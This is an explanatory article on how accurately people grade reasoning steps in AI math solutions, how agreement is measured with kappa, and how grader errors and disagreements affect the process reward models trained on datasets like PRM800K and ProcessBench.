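# How accurately people grade reasoning steps, and what their mistakes do to reward models

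## What it means to grade reasoning step by step

Step grading means judging a written solution one step at a time and recording whether each step is correct. AI developers use it to produce training data. A language model, a program that generates text, usually writes out its reasoning before it answers a math problem, and researchers call this reasoning a chain of thought. People grade samples of it, and developers train a second model to imitate the grades. The second model can score far more solutions than people could read. Developers use its scores to pick the best of many attempts or to reward the first model in further training.

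Later studies followed the example of two early ones. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind collected human grades on school word problems for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did the same with harder problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), and released PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human grades. Both relied on people to notice wrong steps, which can be harder than people expect.

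### A solution with one wrong step

Suppose a problem asks for the largest real number x that satisfies x² − 2x = 3x − 6, and a model writes:

1. Factoring each side gives x(x − 2) = 3(x − 2).
2. Both sides contain the factor x − 2.
3. Dividing by that factor leaves x = 3, so 3 is the only solution.
4. The largest solution is therefore 3.

Step 3 is wrong because it divides by x − 2, which is valid only when x ≠ 2. This loses the solution x = 2, which makes both sides of the equation zero. The final answer is still correct because the lost solution is the smaller one. If the problem had asked for the sum of the solutions, the same mistake would have given 3 instead of 5.

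A grader sees the problem and the steps, usually with some help. Lightman and colleagues showed their graders the correct final answer but withheld any reference solution (a known correct solution) to avoid biasing them toward one approach. Uesato and colleagues did supply a reference solution. In the example above, showing the correct answer could even make the grading less accurate, because a hurried grader who knows that the answer 3 is right has less reason to check step 3 carefully.

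The grader then gives each step a verdict, called the step label. Lightman and colleagues allowed three labels. A positive step is correct, easy to verify and makes progress. A neutral step is correct and easy to verify but makes no progress, which might describe step 2. Every other step is negative, including any step the grader cannot easily verify, even if it is true.

### From labels to a reward model

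A process reward model (PRM) is trained on step labels. Given a problem and a solution, it outputs a probability that each step is correct. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the label the human grader chose. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities together. A PRM trained to mark down careless division might assign 0.99, 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 to the four steps above. The product is about 0.06, and a solution that treated x = 2 separately would easily score higher. If the graders had marked such divisions as correct, the PRM would have been unlikely to assign the 0.10.

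An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from whether the final answer is right. A program can usually check that, so labeling takes little human work, but the program would mark the four-step solution correct. On hard problems, solutions with right answers often contain wrong steps. For *PROCESSBENCH*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts search for errors in model solutions with right final answers. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of such solutions to school word problems and in 51.8% of those to one set of Olympiad-level problems.

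How much the extra human work helps depends on what one measures. On recent science and mathematics exam questions, the PRM of Lightman and colleagues picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time and their ORM 63.8%, although the two models had different training data. Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on steps made almost no difference to final answers but did improve the reasoning. When they rewarded a model directly for right answers, at least 12.4% of its right-answer solutions contained a wrong step, against 3.8% for their best method with feedback on steps. Oddly, their ORM's scores matched the human step labels better than the outcome labels it had trained on. It seems that a model can learn a good deal about sound steps in simple arithmetic from answers alone, though Uesato and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to their dataset.

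### Why graders often stop at the first error

A grader can record a first-error label instead of labelling every step. This label is the position of the earliest wrong step, or a statement that there is none. For the solution above, the label is 3. (Zheng and colleagues count steps from zero, so they would label it 2, and they use −1 for a solution without errors.) The annotation tool documented in Potato's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)* uses first-error labels by default. The grader clicks the first wrong step, and the software marks the earlier ones correct.

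Grading stops there because later steps have no clear status. Step 4 is true and follows from step 3, but it rests on a false claim. Graders will label it correct if they check whether it follows from the previous line, and wrong if they check whether the argument holds up to that point. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a solution that computes x = 2 where x should be 3, then does correct algebra with the wrong number. Graders could disagree about each of those later lines without either side being mistaken.

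Lightman and colleagues left every step after the first error unlabelled. This reduced the labelling work and made the comparison with outcome labels cleaner, because the two kinds of label carry the same information for a fully correct solution. Uesato and colleagues used each label to mean "the steps so far are correct". They asked graders for the first step that either contained incorrect information or would have to be undone before the solution could succeed. They labelled every step before it correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. This turned 1,560 graded solutions into 9,856 step labels, about six for each human judgment, but it also means that one mistake can mislabel several steps. If a grader overlooks the error in step 3 of the example and finds no other, two labels will be wrong.

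### Misses and false alarms

Graders can make two kinds of error. A miss is a wrong step labelled correct, and the miss rate is the share of wrong steps that graders label correct. A false alarm is a correct step labelled wrong, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps that graders label wrong. Uesato and colleagues give an example of a false alarm in which an annotator marked a solution as faulty because of a blank line before the final answer, although the researchers considered it correct.

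The two rates have different denominators, which matters when wrong steps are scarce. If a grader with a miss rate of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2% checks 1,000 steps, 50 of which are wrong, the grader misses 15 wrong steps and flags 19 correct ones. The grader judges 966 steps correctly, only 16 more than someone who marked every step as correct without reading it. More than a third of the 54 steps the grader flags are correct.

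### Agreement is not accuracy

Both rates can be calculated only if someone knows which steps are wrong. Usually nobody does, so projects have two people grade the same material and report how often they agree. Agreement shows whether a procedure gives consistent results. *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (Artstein, 2012) compares this to a thermometer, which is more reliable if its repeated readings vary by 0.1 °C than if they vary by 0.4 °C. But the more consistent thermometer may still read two degrees too high every time. Similarly, two graders can agree on all four steps and both miss the careless division in step 3, the only step that mattered.

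Raw agreement, the share of items on which two graders give the same label, has a further weakness. When nearly all steps are correct, two people who flag steps almost at random will still agree on most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the share of steps the first grader labels correct times the share the second labels correct, plus the same product for steps labeled wrong. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The invented counts below, each for 1,000 steps, show how much kappa can differ from raw agreement.

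| | Wrong steps rare | Wrong steps common |
|---|---|---|
| Both graders label the step correct | 945 | 475 |
| Both label it wrong | 5 | 475 |
| Only the first labels it wrong | 25 | 25 |
| Only the second labels it wrong | 25 | 25 |
| Raw agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Chance agreement | 94.2% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.90 |

Where wrong steps are rare, each grader labels 97% of steps as correct, so chance agreement is 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418. Kappa is then (0.95 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about 0.14. The 95% agreement comes almost entirely from steps that neither grader flagged. Both graders flagged only 5 of the 55 steps that at least one of them flagged.

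The same effect appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two examiners who judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was only 0.18 because few dogs failed. When the same number of agreements was split evenly between the two verdicts, kappa rose to 0.77. In research on step grading, Uesato and colleagues had pairs of graders decide whether whole solutions with correct final answers were free of errors. Agreement was 87% and kappa was 0.34, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement. When graders located the first error in solutions from the training data, agreement was 92% and kappa was 0.915. A first-error label can take as many values as there are steps, so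 two graders seldom agree by chance, and kappa stays close to raw agreement. The errors were also easier to see in this task because many of the solutions had wrong final answers.

Good grading can also produce a low kappa. Two competent graders may call most steps correct because most steps are correct, and *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that kappa does not account for agreement that comes from expertise. Kappa depends on how common wrong steps are as well as on the graders' error rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* traces this dependence through earlier sensitivity studies.

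A second grader might have the same 30% miss rate and 2% false-alarm rate as the grader above. If their mistakes are independent, the two agree on about 94% of the 1,000 steps, kappa is 0.43, and both miss the same four or five of the 50 wrong steps. If they instead miss all the same 15 wrong steps and nothing else changes, agreement rises to 96% and kappa to 0.64, even though neither grader is more accurate and the number of errors missed by both has tripled.

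Krippendorff's alpha is based on the same idea as kappa, but it also handles more than two graders, labels on any scale and missing grades, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* explains. Neither measure can reveal mistakes that all the graders make.

### Where the truth comes from

To count the errors that graders miss, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on those graders. One method is to plant known mistakes in a text and measure the share that graders fail to find. But the researcher chooses these mistakes, and a planted sign error may be easier or harder to spot than the errors a language model makes on its own. The text may also contain errors that nobody planted, and a grader who finds one will appear to have raised a false alarm.

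More often the standard is the judgment of other people. Under adjudication, another grader or a discussion settles each disagreement. A related method keeps only the items on which several experts agree. Uesato and colleagues tested candidate annotators on solutions where three of the researchers had independently identified the same first mistake. Candidates had to get at least three out of four right, and 21 of 91 joined the pool of annotators. Lightman and colleagues had researchers mark the steps that a grader could reasonably call incorrect, and admitted only people who matched these marks at least 75% of the time. Zheng and colleagues added experts, up to five per solution, until three gave the same answer.

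Experts can also share a blind spot, and adjudication won't catch an error that every grader missed, because there is no disagreement to resolve. Requiring consensus also removes difficult material. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of their solutions because the graders didn't agree, so a grader's accuracy on the rest probably overstates accuracy on the whole set. Medicine has the same problem; according to *As if sand were stone*, the expert labels used as the standard for training medical AI usually have very low reliability. Mathematics allows a partial check, because a solution with a wrong final answer must contain a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues found that their experts had agreed on "no error" for such a solution in fewer than 1% of cases. That is reassuring, but the check doesn't work for solutions with a right final answer, like the four-step example.

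Researchers can wait for authors to correct or withdraw published work, which identifies real errors that actual reviewers missed. But this method counts only errors that somebody eventually noticed, so the count is a lower bound, and nobody knows how many more errors reviewers missed. Corrections may also take years, and they don't show how often reviewers objected to sound steps.

The strictest standard is a computer-checked proof, in which someone writes the argument in a formal language and a program verifies every inference. Fatigue and leniency don't affect the program's checks, but those checks cover only the formal version. Someone could easily write a formal proof that 3 is the largest solution of x² − 2x = 3x − 6 without exposing the mistake in step 3. To test that step, somebody has to translate it faithfully, and a translator who knows the mathematics may supply the missing case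 x = 2 without noticing that the original left it out.

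## How often graders agree on step labels

Few studies have measured agreement on step labels, and most of them removed some graders or solutions first. In studies of school mathematics alone, kappa ranges from 0.34 to 0.93. Much of that spread probably comes from what people graded and what the researchers removed, so the figures mean little without those details.

### School word problems

Uesato and colleagues had a second person grade 20% of the solutions they collected for training. The problems came from GSM8K, a public set of grade-school word problems. Graders marked the first major mistake in each solution, with a reference solution for comparison. On the doubly graded solutions, four of the 21 graders agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. The researchers discarded everything those four had labelled, which was 21% of the data and reduced the number of problems from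 675 to 530. They computed the 92% agreement and the kappa of 0.915 after removing this data.

The 0.915 covers only the 17 graders who remained from 91 candidates. It is also biased upward, because Uesato and colleagues used the same solutions to remove graders who disagreed and to measure agreement among those who stayed. They acknowledge the bias but expect it to be small, since most graders agreed with their partners either often or rarely. They also looked at the disputed solutions and found that the four removed graders had usually been wrong, so removing them probably improved accuracy as well as agreement.

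At first the researchers also asked graders to write a corrected version of the wrong step. They stopped doing this, partly because they could not easily compute agreement on corrections. Some graders also stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had used a different but valid method.

Agreement was much lower on solutions with correct final answers, where kappa was 0.34. Two people graded 200 such solutions for each of ten models. On average across the models, at least one grader found a mistake in 13.6% of solutions, but both did in only 2.4%. For the model with the lowest error rate, at least one grader found a mistake in 6.8% of solutions, and the two never found a mistake in the same solution. Uesato and colleagues report an error rate of 3.4% for this model, which is the average of 6.8% and zero.

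These numbers could mean either that the graders missed most mistakes or that most of their objections were false alarms. If every objection was justified and the two graders found mistakes independently, each caught only about 30% of the mistakes, and roughly 27% of the solutions were flawed. If only the shared objections were justified, about 70% of all objections were false alarms. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from agreement rates alone.

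Khalifa, Logeswaran and colleagues (2023) found far higher agreement on similar material in *GRACE*, which presents a method for steering a language model toward correct steps. They wanted to know whether the method reduced mistakes in solutions with correct final answers. They used Uesato and colleagues' definition of a major mistake and also gave annotators reference solutions. Two annotators graded 100 GSM8K solutions with a kappa of 0.93. Because agreement was so high, one annotator alone then graded all 400 solutions in the comparison.

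That kappa of 0.93 is based on very few mistakes. The annotator found a major mistake in 28 of the 400 solutions, or 7%. If mistakes were about as common in the first 100, only seven or eight of those solutions contained one, and the two annotators would have disagreed about just one solution. A second disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.86. The figure also covers only one pair of annotators, whereas Uesato and colleagues used a larger pool.

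Agreement can be less consistent with more annotators. In *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), eight people rated individual steps in solutions to word problems, common-sense questions and a coin-flipping puzzle. They judged each step's relevance, arithmetic, consistency with earlier steps and overall correctness. Agreement varied widely on all four, even on arithmetic, where the instructions asked only whether the calculations in the step were right. The researchers had already clarified the guidelines after seeing the same spread in a pilot. They suspect that the disagreement arises because people reason in different styles. That seems a weak explanation for disagreement about arithmetic, which carelessness would explain at least as well.

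### What PRM800K can show about its graders

Lightman and colleagues screened graders for PRM800K with a test of 30 solutions that the researchers had marked themselves, and the pass mark was 75%. They collected most of the labels in ten rounds, and in each round they randomly mixed 10 to 20 more solutions they had marked into the graders' work as a quality check. They removed graders whose quality slipped too far and turned common mistakes into teaching material.

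The researchers report neither an agreement rate nor the graders' average score on these questions. The pass mark shows only the minimum score graders needed at the time of admission. A candidate could fail seven of the 30 questions and still get in. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because most graders may have scored well above the minimum and the researchers may have picked unusually hard solutions.

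Lightman and colleagues released all 1,085,590 labels they had collected, on 101,599 solutions. They dropped about a quarter of these labels before training because they were for quality control or came from tasks that a grader couldn't complete. Where several people labelled the same quality-control solution, anyone can use the released data to compute how often they agreed. The result would apply only to a small sample that the researchers chose by hand, and calculating the graders' accuracy would also require the researchers' own marks.

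Another way to find misses is to look at solutions with wrong final answers. The researchers deliberately chose such solutions for grading, and only about 14% of the labelled solutions were correct. A grader who passed every step of a wrong-answer solution must have missed an error, except in the few cases where the automatic answer check had misjudged the solution. Counting these misses would give a minimum, because the count would leave out graders who noticed that something was wrong but blamed the wrong step. That may be the more common mistake in PRM800K, because graders saw the correct final answer and so could often tell that a solution contained an error. In the main phase, the task also ended at the first step a grader marked negative, so a grader who wrongly marked an early step negative never reached the real error.

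Indirect evidence suggests that the labels in PRM800K are good enough to be useful. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and compared it with five public PRMs at finding the first error in a solution. It scored 56.5 out of 100 on average, and the best of the others scored 42.1. But a model can learn a lot even when some of its training labels are wrong, so this result doesn't show how many errors PRM800K contains.

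### Doctoral-level graders on harder problems

The most detailed agreement figures come from ProcessBench, the dataset Zheng and colleagues built to test whether models can find the first wrong step. It holds 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from four public sets. GSM8K is the easiest, MATH contains competition problems, and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH contain Olympiad-level problems. For each set, the researchers chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers.

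All the graders had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics, had passed an examination and had completed a tutorial, but they still found the harder problems difficult. Although they did not have to solve the problems, they hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. The researchers therefore gave them reference solutions and answers, but told them to still check the model's solution step by step.

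Zheng and colleagues had three graders label the first error, if any, in each solution, and added a fourth and then a fifth only if no three labels matched. They discarded the solution if no three of the five graders agreed, for example when two chose step 4, two chose step 6 and one found no error. The table shows how soon the graders agreed on the remaining solutions.

| Problem set and final label | Solutions kept | First three graders agree | Fourth grader settles it | Fifth grader settles it |
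|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no error | 193 | 95.9% | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| GSM8K, error | 207 | 66.7% | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| MATH, no error | 406 | 91.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| MATH, error | 594 | 59.4% | 24.4% | 16.2% |
| OlympiadBench, no error | 339 | 85.0% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| OlympiadBench, error | 661 | 52.8% | 24.1% | 23.1% |
| Omni-MATH, no error | 241 | 80.1% | 13.7% | 6.2% |
| Omni-MATH, error | 759 | 47.8% | 25.6% | 26.6% |

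Graders agree less as the problems get harder, and in every set they agree much less on solutions with an error. Agreement on those solutions is lower partly because graders can place the error at any step, while "no error" is a single label. The erroneous Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average. Graders who skim will also tend to agree on "no error", so a few of the GSM8K solutions labeled error-free, where agreement is 95.9%, may contain errors that all three graders missed. Checking the final answers wouldn't reveal these errors, because every solution labeled "no error" has a correct final answer.

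These percentages cover only the solutions that were kept. Zheng and colleagues discarded roughly 30% and don't say how those were spread over the four sets. The first three graders had doctoral-level training and a reference solution to hand. Across all four sets, they agreed on about 66% of the kept solutions. They did not agree on any of the discarded ones, so they agreed on roughly 46% of all the solutions they graded.

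The discards may also make ProcessBench understate how often solutions with right final answers contain a wrong step. Among the kept solutions with right final answers, the share containing a wrong step was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Graders found it harder to agree on solutions with errors, so the researchers probably discarded more of those. However, any false alarms that three graders shared would raise the reported shares. Zheng and colleagues warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad-level problems, and that the discarded solutions may have been beyond their graders' abilities.

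### Mistakes cluster on hard solutions

The table also holds a clue to whether graders' mistakes fall evenly on all solutions or gather on particular ones. Suppose that every grader is right with the same probability p, whatever the solution, and that two wrong graders never choose the same wrong label. Three matching labels are then always correct, and graders can arrive at them as follows:

- The first three graders are all right, which has probability p³.
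- One of the first three is wrong and the fourth is right, which has probability 3p³(1 − p).
- Two of the first four are wrong and the fifth is right, which has probability 6p³(1 − p)².

The sum of these is the probability that the researchers keep the solution. Dividing the first by the sum gives the share of kept solutions on which the first three graders agree. For erroneous Omni-MATH solutions that share is 47.8%, so p must be about 0.76. The fourth grader should then settle 35% of the kept solutions and the fifth 17%, and the researchers should discard about 10% of all solutions. The fourth grader actually settled 25.6% and the fifth 26.6%. For the other sets, the calculation also overestimates the fourth grader's share and underestimates the fifth's.

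| Erroneous solutions | p that fits the first three graders | Fourth / fifth grader, predicted | Fourth / fifth grader, reported | Discards, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.87 | 26% / 7% | 21.3% / 12.1% | 2% |
| MATH | 0.83 | 30% / 10% | 24.4% / 16.2% | 4% |
| OlympiadBench | 0.79 | 33% / 14% | 24.1% / 23.1% | 7% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.76 | 35% / 17% | 25.6% / 26.6% | 10% |

For error-free solutions the calculation predicts even fewer discards. No group comes out above 10%, yet Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% overall.

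The simple model is wrong to assume that p is the same for every solution. When the first three graders disagreed, the fourth and fifth also struggled, as they would if the solution itself was hard to grade. Under the model, the ratio of solutions settled by the fifth grader to those settled by the fourth is 2(1 − p). For erroneous Omni-MATH solutions this ratio was 1.04, which corresponds to graders being right about half the time on the disputed solutions (p ≈ 0.48).

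A mixture of easy and hard solutions fits much better. If every grader is right on 17.5% of the solutions and p is 0.48 on the rest, the shares come out at 47.8%, 25.6% and 26.6%, as reported, and the researchers would discard 44% of the solutions. That is plausible for the hardest of the four sets, since the average across them is 30%. Other mixtures would fit too, so 17.5% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of Omni-MATH solutions that are easy.

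Two other explanations don't work as well. Some graders are surely better than others, but if the researchers assign them at random, the fourth grader is on average as good as the first three, so the predictions stay the same. The assumption that wrong labels never coincide is also unrealistic, since two people can easily overlook the same error, but dropping it makes three matching labels more likely, so discards should be even rarer. The remaining explanation is the solutions themselves. Some may involve mathematics that is too hard for most graders, and in others either of two neighbouring steps could equally well be called the first wrong one.

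Because of this clustering, a grader who is right 76% of the time overall may be nearly perfect on some solutions and right only about half the time on others. Two such graders will also be wrong together more often than if their mistakes were independent.

### Human checks in datasets from 2025 and 2026

More recent datasets cover other subjects and longer solutions. *ProJudge* (Ai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of scientific reasoning, has 50,118 step labels on problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, some with images. Six graders with at least undergraduate-level expertise saw a reference solution and labelled every step. For each wrong step, they also named the type of error and explained it. Solutions averaged 20.8 steps, about three times as many as in ProcessBench. Of the 2,400 solutions, 400 are reference solutions, in which every step simply carries the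 label "correct".

Ai and colleagues had graders label a random subset twice to measure agreement, but their description of the procedure doesn't report the result. They sent solutions with large discrepancies back for regrading and discussed difficult cases in regular meetings. The graders' agreement on their own would therefore have been lower than a figure measured after the meetings, and a first-pass figure would have understated the consistency of the final labels.

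In *AUDIOPROCESSBENCH* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two human reviewers agreed on the positions of errors over 95% of the time and on their types over 85% of the time, but these figures cover only the solutions that were easiest to grade. The dataset contains 23,497 steps from models that answered questions about audio recordings. Two AI models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, labelled the steps first. The reviewers then independently checked 200 solutions drawn at random from those on which the two models agreed about every step and every type of error.

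Where the AI models disagreed, two people graded each solution, and a third graded it if the first two differed. The researchers discarded a solution if all three gave different labels. If the models had disagreed a lot, the researchers first inspected the solution and discarded it if the reasoning or the division into steps was poor. The 95% figure excludes all of these harder solutions. Two strong models from different companies are most likely to agree when an error is obvious, and people are likely to agree about the same errors.

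The lower figure for error types is easier to interpret, because the same two people reviewed the same 200 solutions. Zhao and colleagues distinguish six types, such as hearing a sound that isn't there and getting the order of events wrong. Two people can agree that a step is wrong but classify the error differently.

### Why figures from different tasks are not comparable

Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on 92% of first-error labels for GSM8K solutions. In ProcessBench, the doctoral-level graders all agreed initially on only 66.7% of the GSM8K solutions with an error. This difference alone doesn't show that the ProcessBench graders were worse at grading.

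Part of the gap between the 66.7% and the 92% arises because three people agree less often than two. When a fourth grader settles a solution, one of the three pairs among the first three graders must already have agreed. When a fifth grader settles it, about one pair in six had agreed. Counting agreement by pairs raises the 66.7% to about 76%, which is the figure comparable to the 92%.

Zheng and colleagues also defined mistakes more broadly than Uesato and colleagues did, explicitly counting missing conditions and missing justifications if these affected the solution's validity. The wider definition probably lowers agreement, because people can easily disagree about how much justification a step needs.

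Agreement also depends on how solutions are divided into steps. If one grader objects to an equation and another to the conclusion drawn from it, they count as agreeing only if both are in the same step. Zheng and colleagues found that some models wrote many short fragments and others a few long paragraphs, so they had a language model divide all the solutions again uniformly. Uesato and colleagues treated each new line as a step. Nobody has measured how much of the gap between 76% and 92% comes from differences in how steps were divided.

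Researchers also excluded some graders and solutions, and each exclusion raises the reported agreement by an amount that can't be calculated from the published numbers. Uesato and colleagues removed graders who disagreed with others but kept the solutions, except for some on problems that graders had called ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues removed disputed solutions. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement only where two AI models had already agreed.

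Similar percentages of raw agreement can also have very different kappas. Zhao and colleagues found that 41% of the steps in their whole dataset were wrong. If the 200 audited solutions had the same share of wrong steps, and if the 95% agreement counts individual steps, kappa would be about 0.90. Uesato and colleagues' agreement was only eight points lower, at 87%, but had a kappa of 0.34.

Researchers sometimes choose a task because people can agree on how to grade it. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, wanted graders to be able to identify errors without relying on taste, so they rejected tasks such as summarization, where people differ over which content is important. They designed three tasks with firmer criteria, such as writing a math problem that meets a list of requirements. Their graders judged whole responses, not steps,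 but the choice of task also affects agreement on step labels. BIG-Bench Mistake, for instance, includes solutions to word-sorting problems, where a grader can check each step against the alphabet. High agreement on those problems doesn't show how well people would agree about an Olympiad proof.

Comparisons within a single dataset, such as between the four problem sets in ProcessBench, are more reliable because the graders and rules stay roughly the same.

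## When competent graders can disagree about a step

Graders can disagree about a step because one of them has made a mistake, or because they hold the step to different standards. Suppose a solution contains the line "1,000,003 is prime" with no explanation. One grader rejects it, thinking that 7 divides the number. A short calculation corrects this mistake, since dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 4. Another grader knows that the number is prime but still rejects the line, because the solution gives no reason for it and a reader might have to try all 168 primes below 1,000. A colleague accepts it as a fact that anyone can look up. These two agree about the mathematics, so they need a rule about how much a solution must explain.

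One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether a grader would change the label after learning what the other grader knows. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often each case arises, though it did not study step grading. Experts answered questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, and adjudicators settled 143 disagreements. In 56 of these the answers were interchangeable, and in 52 the difference had no clinical significance. Only 12 were clinically significant, and 10 came from ambiguous questions or evidence. In mathematics, though, even a small slip can invalidate a proof.

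In *Seeing the Big Picture* (2025), two expert mathematics teachers judged 150 items of students' handwritten work and agreed on about 76% of them, which leaves about 36 disagreements. The researchers thought that experts could legitimately disagree about 10 to 20 of the items, so legitimate differences could explain at most 28% to 56% of the disagreements. The rest were presumably mistakes by one teacher or the other.

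### Steps that divide careful graders

The step with the unexplained prime skips a justification, and its correct label depends on the dataset's rules. Lightman and colleagues' graders had to mark a step negative if they couldn't easily verify it. The labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), which describes a PRM for several subjects, likewise make a step "BAD" if checking it takes extensive effort. But under the rules of *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a plausible claim isn't an error merely because its proof is missing. Graders following the same rule can also disagree, because one with a computer can quickly verify the prime and one without may not be able to.

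Graders may also differ over whether a citation is enough. Dreher and Heinze (2018), in *Mathematicians' Criteria for Accepting Theorems and Proofs*, asked 243 research mathematicians when they accept a theorem in their own work. A minority insisted on checking every step themselves. The rest split almost evenly between those who relied more on their own partial checks and those who relied more on refereed journals. These are self-reports about research, and people may grade differently.

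A solution can also reach a true claim by an invalid inference. For example, a solution might say "f(x) = x⁴ has derivative 0 at x = 0, so it has a minimum there." The function does have a minimum at 0, but the same reasoning would wrongly give x³ a minimum at 0. The line doesn't show whether the writer also noticed that x⁴ is never negative, so a strict grader rejects the inference, while a lenient one assumes the writer noticed and left it out.

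Valid steps built on an earlier error cause a different problem. Suppose a solution computes 7 × 8 = 54 and then 54 + 6 = 60. The addition is right, but under Uesato and colleagues' rule the second step counts as incorrect because it follows an error. *AutoPRM* (2024) applies the same rule to its human labels. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) instead has an AI model judge separately whether a step is valid on its own and whether it is consistent with what came before. That is clearer, but the consistency test covers both the previous steps and the established truth, so it is unclear how to judge 54 + 6 = 60, which agrees with the previous step but conflicts with the truth.

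A later step may also correct the mistake, as in "In fact 7 × 8 is 56, so the total is 62." VersaPRM's rules allow a "GOOD" label for such a correction, but a grader must still decide whether the original mistake counts as an error. Models also often try an idea and abandon it, and this exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement in the pilot for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Pairs of reviewers agreed 85.9% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43.4% of the time on exactly where it was. When labels one step apart counted as a match, agreement on the position rose to 64.3%.

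A correct step can also be useless, such as rewriting 2x + 3 = 11 as 11 = 2x + 3. Lightman and colleagues added the neutral label for such steps. In their first phase of data collection, graders labelled several candidate next steps, and the solution continued from a random positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. *PRMBench* (2025), a test for PRMs, scores validity and redundancy separately. Usefulness can be hard to judge before seeing the steps that follow. Rewriting x² + 6x as x² + 6x + 9 − 9 looks pointless until the next line turns the first three terms into (x + 3)².

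Sometimes graders can disagree because the problem itself is ambiguous. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) contains 272 university-level proof problems, one of which asks for a path of k vertices through a network of n vertices, where k can be any positive integer. Many textbooks define a path as a route that never visits the same vertex twice, and no such route exists when k is larger than n. One of the problem's two marking schemes includes a note that vertices may repeat, and a grader without that note could reject a correct solution.

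Another QEDBENCH problem is false as written. It concerns orderings of the numbers 1 to n. Let E(n, k) be the number of orderings with exactly k places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The problem asks for a proof that the alternating sum E(n, 0) − E(n, 1) + E(n, 2) − … equals the number of orderings that go alternately up and down. For n = 2 the sum is 1 − 1 = 0, but the ordering 1, 2 qualifies. Any proof of the statement as written must therefore contain an error, and a solution that handles even n correctly proves a different statement. The marking schemes give credit for such a solution, but a grader who reads the problem literally might not.

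Graders who agree on everything else can disagree about a slip that is easy to repair. In a proof that 24 divides p² − 1 for every prime p greater than 3, someone might write "every prime is odd, so 8 divides p² − 1." The first half is false because 2 is prime, but the theorem excludes 2, and adding "greater than 3" repairs the line. According to Scientific American, the graders in First Proof, a test of AI on research mathematics, accepted proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to patch. QEDBENCH, where the pass mark is 0.9, gives 0.9 to a proof with a small oversight, such as a missing edge case, and 0.75 to one with an isolated error. Forgetting the prime 2 fits both descriptions, so of two experts following the same scale, one could pass the proof and the other fail it.

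### When mathematicians judge the same proof

Mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid even when the material is elementary. For *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues asked 109 research-active mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and the answers differed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

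The researchers then showed participants who had accepted the argument an objection that other mathematicians had raised. Most kept their original judgment. If they had simply overlooked the flaw, the objection should have changed their minds, which suggests that they knew of the flaw or thought it didn't matter. Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians today do not share a single standard of validity.

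That conclusion seems right for this proof, but the evidence is not conclusive. People are often reluctant to withdraw a judgment they have just made, even when the objection is good. Applied mathematicians may also have less practice checking proofs, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from missed errors. Those who rejected the proof were more confident, but this fits either explanation, because a grader who has found a flaw can point to it, while one who accepts a proof can only report finding nothing wrong.

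*On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) limits how far the result extends. In this later study, 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but there was a strong consensus that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They regarded the disputed arguments as atypical and knew that many colleagues might judge them differently. Legitimate disagreement may therefore be concentrated in unusual arguments. But agreement that good ordinary proofs are valid doesn't show how mathematicians would judge ordinary proofs with gaps, which graders of AI solutions often see.

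Graders' judgments can also depend on who they think wrote the argument. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* describes interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which were attributed either to fellow mathematicians or to undergraduates. The mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the attribution. A reader may assume that a colleague could fill a gap but doubt that a student could. Graders of AI solutions have no settled convention for this, so one may treat a language model as an expert who left out an obvious step, while another treats it as a student who has to show they understand that step.

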